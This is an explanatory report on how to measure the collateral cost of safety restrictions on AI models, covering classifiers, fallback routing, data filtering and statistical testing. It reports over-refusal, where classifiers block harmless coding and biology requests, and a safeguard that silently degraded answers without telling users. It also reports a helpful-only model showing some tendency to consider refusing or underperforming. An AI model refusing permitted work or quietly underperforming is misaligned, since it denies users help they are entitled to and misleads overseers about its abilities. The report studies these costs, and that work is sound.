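# Measuring what safety restrictions in a few domains cost an AI model's general performance

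## What is restricted, where, and what counts as a cost

A large language model is a program that produces text and computer code using billions of numbers called weights. Its developer sets these weights by training the program on an enormous body of writing. A model uses the same weights for every subject, whether contract law or protein chemistry. But the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of the GPT models), restrict them in a few subjects where expert help could lead to mass casualties or serious damage, mainly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

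The developers point to what the models can now do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, if it has the right tools and without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company could not say with full confidence whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic therefore applies the protections that a model that could give such help would need.

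Most dangerous knowledge also has beneficial uses. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the standard example of text about pathogens, which helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a pathogen. A restriction aimed at weapons may therefore make the model less useful to a doctor. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, the restriction might conceivably make it less useful to a lawyer too. Any such drop in performance outside the restricted subject is a collateral loss.

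### The path of a request

A programmer might paste code into a chat application and ask why the program crashes whenever somebody types a long name. The likely cause is a buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the memory it set aside for the name. Attackers exploit the same kind of bug, so this innocent question shares much of its vocabulary with hacking.

The application first puts a system prompt, a block of standing instructions from the company that runs the service, in front of the question. This prompt can change the result by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that when Anthropic tested a later Claude model on its consumer site, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests with no change to the weights.

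A classifier, a separate and usually much smaller AI system, then checks the input for signs of a restricted subject. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page for users, explains that the company's checks cover stored memory, web search results and files as well as the typed question. The classifier might therefore pass the programmer's question but flag an attached log file.

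These checks often work in stages, because checking every message carefully would take a lot of computation. For cybersecurity, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that runs on the model's activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text). The probe passes suspicious conversations to a trained classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to identify conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" to determine which category of threat, if any, the response falls into.

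If the question passes, the model generates an answer piece by piece, and checking continues throughout. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system can pause the text as it is being sent to the user, run a second check, and either block the rest or let it continue.

Routing determines what happens to a flagged request. The system may refuse the request or send it to a weaker model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's own applications fall back automatically and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to turn fallback on. Otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they receive a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

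After a fallback, the API can also send later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. In the applications, the weaker model stays selected until the user switches back. So if the classifier flags the programmer's crash question, the next question, about the colour of a button, may also go to the weaker model.

Everything on this path apart from the weights makes up the wrapper: system prompt, classifiers, routing and fallback.

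### Where each restriction acts

Developers have four main ways to restrict a model. Data filtering removes dangerous documents before training, so the model is never trained on them. Unlearning trains a finished model further to erase chosen knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests, but it still changes the weights the model uses for everything else. Classifier gating uses a classifier to stop the requests or answers it flags, and is the only one of the four that does not affect the model's weights.

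The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that developers relied more on safeguards applied after deployment than on experimental methods such as unlearning, because the safeguards could be implemented and assessed more reliably. Commercial models have still had some restrictions built in during training. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

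Some safeguards depend on both the model's weights and the system around them, so the same weights can produce different answers to the same prompt for different users. OpenAI trained a second, more cautious refusal boundary into Astra's weights and uses a switch outside them to enable it for accounts that it assesses as higher risk. Access programmes instead loosen safeguards for approved users. Anthropic has offered verified security professionals three tiers of looser cyber safeguards since October 2026.

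### Three distances from the restricted subject

A drop in a model's performance in virology would need a very different explanation from a drop in tax law, so any measurement has to record how closely the affected domain is related to the restriction's target. Three categories are enough for most purposes. The restricted domain is the subject the restriction targets, an adjacent domain is legitimate work that shares knowledge or vocabulary with that subject, and an unrelated domain is anything else.

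| Distance | A biology question | A programming question |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | How could someone make a respiratory virus spread more easily? | Can you turn this browser bug into a working exploit? |
| Adjacent | Which antiviral suits a flu patient with failing kidneys? | Why does this program crash on long names, and how do I fix it? |
| Unrelated | Why do many birds lay more eggs farther from the equator? | How do I make this booking page fit a phone screen? |

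A worse score on the top row means that the restriction works. Only losses on the lower two rows are collateral.

Developers decide where the top row ends, and they revise that decision. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four tiers. Malware development is prohibited use, exploit development is high-risk dual use, and debugging and the repair of known flaws are benign. The low-risk tier, between high-risk dual use and benign, includes activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic calls this tier a "safety margin" and deliberately blocks a large fraction of it. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so some harmless requests are blocked. BioTIER, a test described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, similarly sorts biology prompts into benign, dual-use and high-risk.

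Whether a blocked request counts as a cost depends on where the border of the restriction lies. In September 2026 Anthropic began to let its general-access Fable model search source code for vulnerabilities, but it kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often work. A blocked search of source code is now a false positive, a harmless request that a classifier flags. Under the earlier policy, which aimed to stop the model from finding the most difficult vulnerabilities, the same block could have counted as a success. In biology, the restriction once covered nearly the whole subject. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic sent most requests related to biology and chemistry to a weaker model, possibly including the question about birds' eggs. Because the restrictions change, it is better to fix the distances by subject matter than by what a classifier blocks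 in a given month.

### Lost knowledge, refusal and interception

Suppose a restricted model does worse than its unrestricted twin on a medical exam. There are three quite different ways for this to happen.

A restricted model may fail to answer a question for three reasons. First, filtering or unlearning may have left the weights without the facts or skills needed to answer, in which case rewording the question will not recover them. Someone can still paste the missing material into the conversation or train the model on it again, which the Frontier Model Forum counts as a main weakness of these methods. Second, the weights may still hold the knowledge, but the model has learned to decline. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Third, a classifier may have intercepted the question, so that the model under test contributed no answer. If the classifier is a probe that reads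 the model's activations, the model has already begun to process the question by then.

The three can leave different traces: a wrong answer, a written refusal, or a block notice or another model's name on the reply. But in many cases they are harder to tell apart. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", training that rewards the most helpful answer its safety policy permits. A model trained this way can answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the specifics. A grader with a checklist of specifics will mark the answer down as if the model didn't know them.

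A safeguard can also lower the quality of a reply without any sign in the reply itself. Fable 5 first shipped with a safeguard that would "limit effectiveness" on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible fallback, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. An outside tester who ran such questions in the first days could not have reliably distinguished the safeguard's effect from a weakness in the model.

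Testers can partly separate these causes. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested a pre-release version of Astra with the production classifiers off, so they could not intercept any answers. It then reported "refusal-corrected" accuracy, the share of correct answers among the questions that the model did not refuse. Astra scored 57.8% on a virology test by this measure. The correction makes models harder to compare, because two models that refuse different questions are scored on different sets of questions. Testers can also use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse. This method is imperfect too, as Anthropic saw its helpful-only version show some tendency to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of dangerous or dual-use biology tasks.

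### How far each kind of loss can travel

Unlearning worsens a model's answers about dangerous viruses by adjusting weights that also contribute to its answers about immunology, and perhaps about statistics. Filtering the training data can harm general performance in a different way, because a model that never sees a paper on viral transmission also misses what the paper teaches about cell biology, experimental design and scientific English.

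Anthropic said that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, was not optimised for cybersecurity and that any skill it has there "likely emerges from its general capabilities". If hacking ability grows out of general programming ability, then removing much of a model's hacking ability should put its programming at risk. But this is an inference from a developer's guess, and it doesn't show how large the loss would be. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that removing all dual-use content "would severely degrade model usefulness" is also a forecast. A narrow filter that drops only a small share of the documents might do too little harm to detect. Refusal training also changes the shared weights, so its effects could spread to other skills.

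With interception, by contrast, if the classifier lets a request through, the same weights process the same text, so the answer is the one an unguarded model would have given, apart from the ordinary randomness in how models write. Anthropic relies on this when it sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable has extra classifiers and is for the public, while Claude Mythos has some of them lifted and is for vetted users.

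The guarantee covers single requests and holds only if the system prompt and settings also match. It is weaker for long conversations, because of the routing memory, and for long tasks that a model carries out in many steps on its own. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes a test of such tasks in which the weaker model took over from Fable 5 partway through a task. The task received a single grade, even though two different models had completed its steps.

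### Ability and delivered performance

Safety restrictions can have two kinds of cost. They can reduce the model's ability, which is what the weights can do when nothing blocks them, and they can reduce delivered performance, which is what a user of the product receives.

A little algebra relates them. Let p be the share of requests that the classifiers flag. Let U be the model's average score on the requests that pass, F the average score it would have earned on the flagged ones, and R the average score of whatever the user gets in their place. Then:

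ability = (1 − p)U + pF

delivered performance = (1 − p)U + pR

The wrapper therefore lowers the user's average score by p(F − R). Suppose the classifiers flag 5% of requests, on which the model would have scored 80. If a weaker model that scores 70 answers them, the average falls by half a point. If the user gets refusals, which score zero, it falls by four points. A restriction inside the weights, by contrast, can lower U and F themselves, and a lower U affects people whose requests no classifier flagged.

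A model's measured score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. Vals AI, an independent testing company, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy was 93.18% when flagged questions were passed to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when every refusal was counted as a failure. The gap implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered nearly 38% of the questions. Neither figure measures Fable 5's underlying ability, since the first includes another model's work and the second treats unanswered questions as wrong. An average over many subjects can hide a very large loss in one of them. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in counting lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

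Accuracy scores also don't measure the delay when a model declines a first attempt, or the charges users can face for refusals. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those in biology, reasoning that false positives there are rare.

The two costs are also fixed in different ways. A developer can retune a classifier at any time, but restoring knowledge missing from the weights takes further training. A hospital choosing a product mostly needs to know how well it performs as delivered, while a developer deciding whether to filter its next training set needs to know how filtering affects the model's ability. To be useful to both, the evidence on each method has to show how much performance falls, how close the affected tasks are to the restricted domain, and whether the fall comes from the weights or from the wrapper around the model.

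## How to set up the comparison and read the numbers

Suppose a company filters dangerous biology out of the training data for a new model, and the model scores 84% on a broad test of reasoning. The company's previous model, trained without the filter, scored 80%. The higher score doesn't mean the filter did no harm, because the new model is probably also larger and was probably trained for longer on better data. Without the filter it might have scored 87%, in which case the filter lowered the score by three points and the other improvements more than made up for the loss.

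To measure how a restriction affects general performance, a tester needs a matched pair, meaning two systems that differ only in that restriction. A rival company's model is a poor comparison because it differs in almost everything.

### Building a matched pair

Classifier gating is the easiest restriction to test, because a tester can run the same weights with the classifiers on and then off. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two forms of one model, come close to this comparison. For refusal training, the natural comparison is with the helpful-only model, and for unlearning, it is with the model before the procedure. Data filtering is expensive to test because the developer has to train a second model from scratch on the unfiltered data and keep everything else the same.

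Some of these pairs differ in more than the restriction being tested. Unlearning targets particular knowledge, but it also involves extra training, which can itself change how a model behaves. A tester can separate the two effects by giving another copy of the model the same amount of training on harmless material. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this kind of control to study how models' behaviour changes after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. Models fine-tuned on harmful medical advice shifted far more than the control models, which were fine-tuned on correct medical advice.

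Random choices during training also make models trained by the same recipe come out slightly different. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from research on compression, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources. Researchers who compress models, like those who restrict them, need to know whether the change made the model worse. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two compression methods that each use a small sample of text to tune the result. Drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. A developer with one filtered model and one unfiltered model can't distinguish a small effect of the filter from this kind of random variation, and needs several pairs.

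### Subtracting question by question

Once the pair exists, both systems answer the same questions. For each question the tester subtracts the restricted system's score from the unrestricted system's score, and the average of these differences is the cost. If every answer is simply right or wrong, this becomes:

cost = (b − c) / n

Let n be the number of questions, b the number that only the unrestricted system gets right, and c the number that only the restricted system gets right. The restricted system's accuracy is lower by (b − c)/n. In a hypothetical test with n = 1,000, b = 60 and c = 40, the drop is 2 percentage points.

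That figure would come out differently with another 1,000 questions. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as the square root of the variance of the per-question differences divided by n. For right-or-wrong answers there is a handy simplification, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive for two systems of equal accuracy. It is a good approximation whenever the cost is small:

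standard error ≈ √(d / n)

Here, d is the share of questions that exactly one of the two systems answers correctly. In the example it is 10%, so the standard error is √(0.1 / 1,000), or one point. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true accuracy losses that fit the data reasonably well, extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the example it runs from roughly 0 to 4 points.

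With only the two overall scores, a tester would have to treat them as results from two separate exams. If both scores were near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and its interval would run from about −2.4 to 6.4. Pairing the answers by question is more precise because questions that both systems get right, or both get wrong, cancel out in the subtraction.

Pairing requires the result for every question, but developers may publish only the totals. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none came with question-level results for the tests it relied on. Totals can hide differences between the two versions. Among 1,707 comparisons that Singh collected from public records, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. A restricted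 model could likewise lose marks in immunology, gain the same number elsewhere by chance, and end up with the same total.

### How many questions a test needs

Testers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real loss, and ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a loss of a given size L if it exists. Under those conventions, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes:

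n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / L²

If the two systems disagree on 10% of questions, detecting a one-point loss takes about 7,800 questions, and detecting a half-point loss takes four times as many. Most well-known tests are much smaller, as the figures below show. They assume the same disagreement rate and one answer per question.

| Test | Number of questions or tasks | Smallest loss detected with 80% power |
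|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89 | 9.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 6.3 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 500 | 4.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 12,032 | 0.8 points |

The 10% figure for d is a guess borrowed from compression, where Kübler and colleagues describe it as typical. In their own tests, most compressed models disagreed with the originals on between 3% and 13% of questions. Rerunning an unchanged model, or running it on different hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its results, because tiny rounding errors can build up into a different answer. Safety restrictions may produce more or less disagreement than compression, so a tester should measure d on the actual pair of models before choosing the number of questions.

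A cheaper way to gain precision is to have each system answer every question several times and average the results. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates noise due to a model answering the same question differently from noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that variation in a model's answers is usually the larger source in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

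Averaging repeated attempts helps only up to a point, because five attempts at each of 89 tasks produce 445 results but still sample only 89 tasks. Questions that share material cause a similar problem. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. A security test with ten questions about the same program would need the same kind of correction.

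### When a test finds no drop

A developer who tests a restricted model on 500 questions can truthfully report "no significant drop" even when the data are compatible with a loss of nearly five points. With 10% disagreement, such a test would detect a real one-point loss only about 11% of the time. If the restricted model scores two points lower, the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, which includes zero, so the drop is not significant.

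An equivalence test presumes that a difference is too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise. The tester chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would count as negligible. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends declaring the margin before running the test, then computing the 95% interval for the difference and checking whether all of it lies inside the margin. For a safety restriction, only losses matter, so the tester needs to check just one end of the interval, which is called a non-inferiority test.

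With a margin of two points, the 500-question test is too small to support the claim, because the interval reaches 2.8 points even if the two systems score exactly the same. The same formula as before gives the required number of questions, with the margin in place of L. If the true loss is zero, a two-point margin requires about 2,000 questions and a one-point margin about 7,800. If the true loss is one point and the margin is two, only one point of room remains, so the test again requires about 7,800.

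In Singh's planning tables, which use a slightly looser standard, the required sample is 2,164 questions for MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but only 749 for GPQA, a harder exam. GPQA needs fewer questions because compressed models disagreed with their originals on about 5% of its questions, compared with 14% for MMLU. The tables are meant for testing the two-sided claim that a model is neither worse nor better, but their formula gives 80% power for the one-sided claim that it is no worse. Reaching 80% power for the two-sided claim takes nearly 40% more questions.

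The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a difference of ten points between the languages, and all 12 models tested for equivalence passed. Paired tests still found a real difference between the languages for four of them, of up to 4.8 points. Both findings are correct, but with a ten-point margin, a model could pass despite a collateral loss that most users would notice.

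Choosing the margin after seeing the results is no better, because the data will always satisfy some margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from its own data, so it presents them as bounds on how large an effect could be and does not claim equivalence. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit had a margin set in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible".

Testers can also check the test itself before trusting a null result. Kaplan begins by comparing a model with itself, using two independent sets of its answers. The difference should be zero, so any departure shows how noisy the method is. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which set out the method, reported a difference of −0.05 on the scoring scale over 220 prompts, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.08. The drift study then added "known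 doses", models altered by a controlled amount, to find the smallest change the method could detect. A claim that a restriction does not reduce performance is much more persuasive if the same test has detected a small loss introduced on purpose.

### Three ways to score a refusal

Restricted systems sometimes refuse to answer a question. A tester can count the refusal as a failure, score the fallback model's answer instead, or leave the question out.

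On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the unrestricted model gets 800 right. The classifiers flag 100 of the questions, which are harder than the rest. The unrestricted model gets 60 of the flagged questions right and 740 of the other 900. The fallback model gets 45 of the flagged questions right.

| How the tester counts a refusal | Restricted system's score | Apparent cost, against 80.0% |
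|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 740 of 1,000, or 74.0% | 6.0 points |
| As the fallback model's answer | 785 of 1,000, or 78.5% | 1.5 points |
| Left out | 740 of 900, or 82.2% | a gain of 2.2 points |

The apparent gain arises because the tester excluded 100 hard questions from one system's score but not from the other's. If the classifiers had flagged easy questions instead, the same rule would have shown a false loss on top of any real one. The tester should drop the flagged questions from both sides. Both systems then score 82.2%, and the measured loss is zero. This comparison correctly tests whether the restriction changed the answers that got through, but it doesn't measure the effect on users whose requests were blocked.

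Counting refusals as failures suits a company whose software calls the model directly with no fallback turned on. The fallback rule suits someone using a chat application, and its result depends partly on which model answers the flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 at launch and now go to Opus 5. Such a change can move the score even if Fable 5 and its classifiers stay the same.

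In June 2026, independent testers of Fable 5 had to choose between what *Claude's Benchmark Problems* calls a "pure" evaluation, which is meant to exclude the fallback model's influence, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. This choice explains the gap between Vals AI's two GPQA scores for the model. Pure evaluations took extra work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because it recorded model switches in a separate log instead of in the answer, and testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what.

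Refusals can also change which tasks a benchmark includes for every model. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks when they prepared version 4.0, two of them because of refusals. That is sensible for a leaderboard meant to rank ability, but it removes tasks on which a restriction would lower a model's score. Similarly, Anthropic published no separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work. An average of Fable 5's published coding scores therefore leaves out one of the kinds of work where a loss is most likely.

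### What the test contains

Tests used to measure general performance often include the restricted subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology and computer security, so unlearning studies often score those two separately. GPQA includes biology and chemistry. About a fifth of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which appears to test ordinary command-line work, triggered a safety refusal.

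Suppose a restriction lowers a model's score on 100 virology questions from 80% to 30% and changes nothing else. On a 2,000-question test that contains them, the average falls by 2.5 points. The whole loss is in one subject, so it would be wrong to report that the restriction lowers general ability by 2.5 points. If the questions belong to the restricted domain, the loss is intended rather than collateral. Testers should therefore sort the questions into restricted, adjacent and unrelated groups before running the test, and report each group's results separately.

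Averages can hide losses as well as exaggerate them. If a test has twenty fields of 100 questions each and a restriction lowers the immunology score by 15 points, the overall average drops by only 0.75 points. If the systems with and without the restriction disagree on 10% of all questions, the standard error is 0.7 points, so the drop can't be distinguished from noise. Within immunology, if they disagree on 25 of the 100 questions, the standard error is about 5 points, and the 15-point loss is about three times that.

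Testing every field separately makes false alarms more likely. With twenty fields and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Kübler and colleagues address this with a "max drop" test, which takes the field with the most striking drop and simulates how often chance alone would produce one as striking in any field. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, accuracy was only 0.11 points lower overall. Pooling all the questions revealed nothing unusual (p = 0.21, meaning that chance would produce a drop at least that large 21% of the time), but the max-drop test gave p = 0.014. The study tested many versions, so that one result might itself be due to chance. For safety restrictions, it is often simpler to name the adjacent fields most at risk beforehand and put most of the questions there.

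Saturated tests, on which models already get nearly everything right, are misleading because most of their questions are too easy to expose a moderate loss of ability. Suppose two systems both score 97% on 500 questions and disagree on only 1% of them. The standard error of the difference is under half a point, so the pair comfortably passes an equivalence test with a two-point margin, but one system could still be moderately less capable. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated, with Mythos 5 scoring 94.1%, and plans to stop reporting it for future models.

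Questions that are far too hard are equally uninformative. When Kübler and colleagues ran a small model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness added, it got 5,604 of the 12,032 questions either always right or always wrong. They recommend removing such questions when looking for degradation, since they take time to run and add almost no signal. Faulty tasks are harder to remove because a tester may not know which ones are faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, are broken.

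### Noise from the test setup

On programming tests, the model works as an agent, meaning it writes commands, reads the results and tries again. A program called a harness connects the model to the computer that runs the commands. The harness and the computer both affect the score.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 reports two scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's official leaderboard, got 81%, and Anthropic got 83% with the same harness and reasoning setting. Anthropic had also switched its own harness from Terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent, because Terminus-2 produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at a very high reasoning setting. The extra timeouts came from the way Terminus-2 waits for commands to finish, which is unrelated to how well a model programs.

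Ordinary randomness may explain the whole two-point gap. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the tester picks. Two points is also about the size of loss that researchers might hope to detect when they study a narrow safety restriction.

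The computer's memory and processing power also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource limits with the same model, harness and tasks. Under the strictest limit, the system killed any task the moment it exceeded its specified memory. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, which explains only part of the gain. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in tasks that the model would have failed anyway, so the score barely changed. Beyond that point, the model could use methods that need more resources, such as installing large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory before it wrote any code.

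On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises treating leaderboard gaps under three points with suspicion unless the setups are documented and matched.

Other parts of the setup can affect scores far more. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by the research group Epoch AI in which one open model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some companies' servers and below 40% through others. Singh changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the same model-written text, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A restricted model that has learned to begin its answers with a warning could lose marks in the same way, even if it knows as much as before.

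When another AI model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions add more uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, finds in two applications that standard errors that ignore these choices are 53% to 70% too small.

A matched pair removes much of this trouble if both systems run on the same machines, with the same harness and grader, at about the same time. Two published scores from different testers are not a matched comparison, even if the models are a matched pair. The scores may not even cover the same questions. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure problems.

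Even when the setups match, restrictions can still interact with them. Classifier checks take time, so a tight deadline could cause extra timeouts for the restricted system alone, lowering its delivered performance but not its ability. Generous time limits help prevent this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task, and the strongest models rarely or never run out of time.

### Reporting cost beside strength

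A small drop in general performance is a good result only if the restriction works, because a filter that removes nothing would cause no drop. A tester therefore has to measure how well the restriction works as carefully as the drop in performance.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test of dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. Method A lowers that score to 65% and lowers scores on unrelated subjects by 0.2 points. Method B lowers it to 30%, with a 1.5-point drop on unrelated subjects. Method A does less damage to unrelated subjects, but it leaves nearly all the dangerous knowledge in place. For each point removed from the dangerous-biology score, the two methods do about the same damage elsewhere. A stronger version of A might not keep to that rate, since the last few points may be much harder to remove than the first. The fair comparison is to run each method at several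 strengths and see which does less damage elsewhere when both have lowered the dangerous-biology score to the same level.

The measure of a restriction's strength should reflect what a determined person could still get out of the system. A model may refuse every question in a plain test but answer half of them when they are reworded. Reporting only the plain test would make refusal training look far stronger than it is, and any loss in general performance would seem small for the protection gained.

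The choice of fallback model affects both how much the restriction limits attackers and how much it lowers measured performance. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well on cybersecurity tests as Opus 4.8, its fallback model at launch, so the restriction reduces the available help only to the weaker model's level. A stronger fallback model would give better answers to harmless questions caught by mistake, which would reduce the measured performance loss. It would also give more help to any attacker whose requests the classifiers caught.

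## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The training set of a large language model can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so a developer who wants to leave out the dangerous ones needs software to find them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in detail. They aimed to remove text about biology that could help someone make a weapon and to keep everything else.

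### From keyword list to finished model

The process starts with a keyword screen, which takes little computation. The researchers used a language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from a collection of papers on weapons-relevant biology, choosing terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. Software then checked every document against this list. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, including about 92% of the web documents, went into the training set without further screening.

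On one set of labelled documents, the keyword screen flagged 98% of those on dangerous biology, but these made up only 44% of everything it flagged. Its keywords include "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics", which are common in harmless medicine and biology. Deleting everything the screen flags will therefore remove a lot of text from adjacent domains.

A classifier can keep some of that text in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model on about 198,000 labelled documents and ran it on the documents that the keywords had flagged. The model scores each document, and the filter removes those above a chosen threshold. In the final phase of training, which uses more scientific and instructional text, the filter removed about 5% of the documents with a threshold of 0.0105 and about 2% with a threshold of 0.5.

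The researchers replaced some of the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text similar. They also repeated a little of the data so that every model trained on the same amount of text, and they trained each model from scratch. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

### A clean pair at a high price

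Filtering the training data allows a cleaner comparison than any other restriction that changes a model's weights. The filtered and unfiltered models share a design, a training recipe and an amount of text, and differ only in which documents they were trained on. Unlearning takes much less compute, but its extra training complicates the comparison. Even with filtering, some of the difference in performance comes from the replacement text and from random choices during training.

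The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each took about five days to train on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the contract for all the project's training runs cost $476,000. A company that wanted both a filtered and an unfiltered model the size of its best one would have to pay for its most expensive training run twice. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of training two separately filtered frontier models prohibitive.

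Companies could run the experiment on smaller models, and may have done so. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, said that AI companies "could absolutely do this" but are "incredibly secretive". OpenAI disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the training data for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, no developer that mentions such filtering explains precisely how much it removed or how it measured the result.

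### Test scores with and without the filter

*Deep Ignorance* compares one unfiltered model with four whose training data was filtered, in each phase of training, by either keywords alone or keywords plus the classifier. The dangerous-biology column shows scores on 868 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons. The researchers had dropped the questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. Guessing would score 25%.

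| Filter in main phase, then final phase | Dangerous biology | MMLU | PIQA (physical common sense) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Keywords, keywords | 35.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Keywords, classifier | 34.0% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier, classifier | 35.3% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
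| Classifier, keywords | 36.8% | 43.2% | 77.2% | 48.9% | 55.7% |

On dangerous biology, the filters removed about a third to a half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. This effect was hard to undo, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of weapons-related biology.

The effect on general performance is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation in unrelated capabilities, but all four filtered models scored below the unfiltered one on MMLU, and the two whose final-phase data was filtered by keywords alone each lost 1.7 points. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points even if the models had answered separate sets of questions. The 95% interval is then a loss of 0.5 to 2.9 points for each of those two models, and between a 1.3-point loss and a 1.1-point gain for the model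 that lost only 0.1 points.

These intervals account only for variation in which questions are on the test. The LAMBADA results suggest that scores can also vary a lot for other reasons. One filtered model gained 7 points on LAMBADA, but removing papers about viruses is unlikely to make a model better at finishing passages. A different table in the paper lists the unfiltered model at 51.9% on LAMBADA and 45.7% on MMLU, with almost the same scores as before for that filtered model. Using those figures, the LAMBADA gain is only about 2 points, and the MMLU loss is 1.0 points instead of 0.1.

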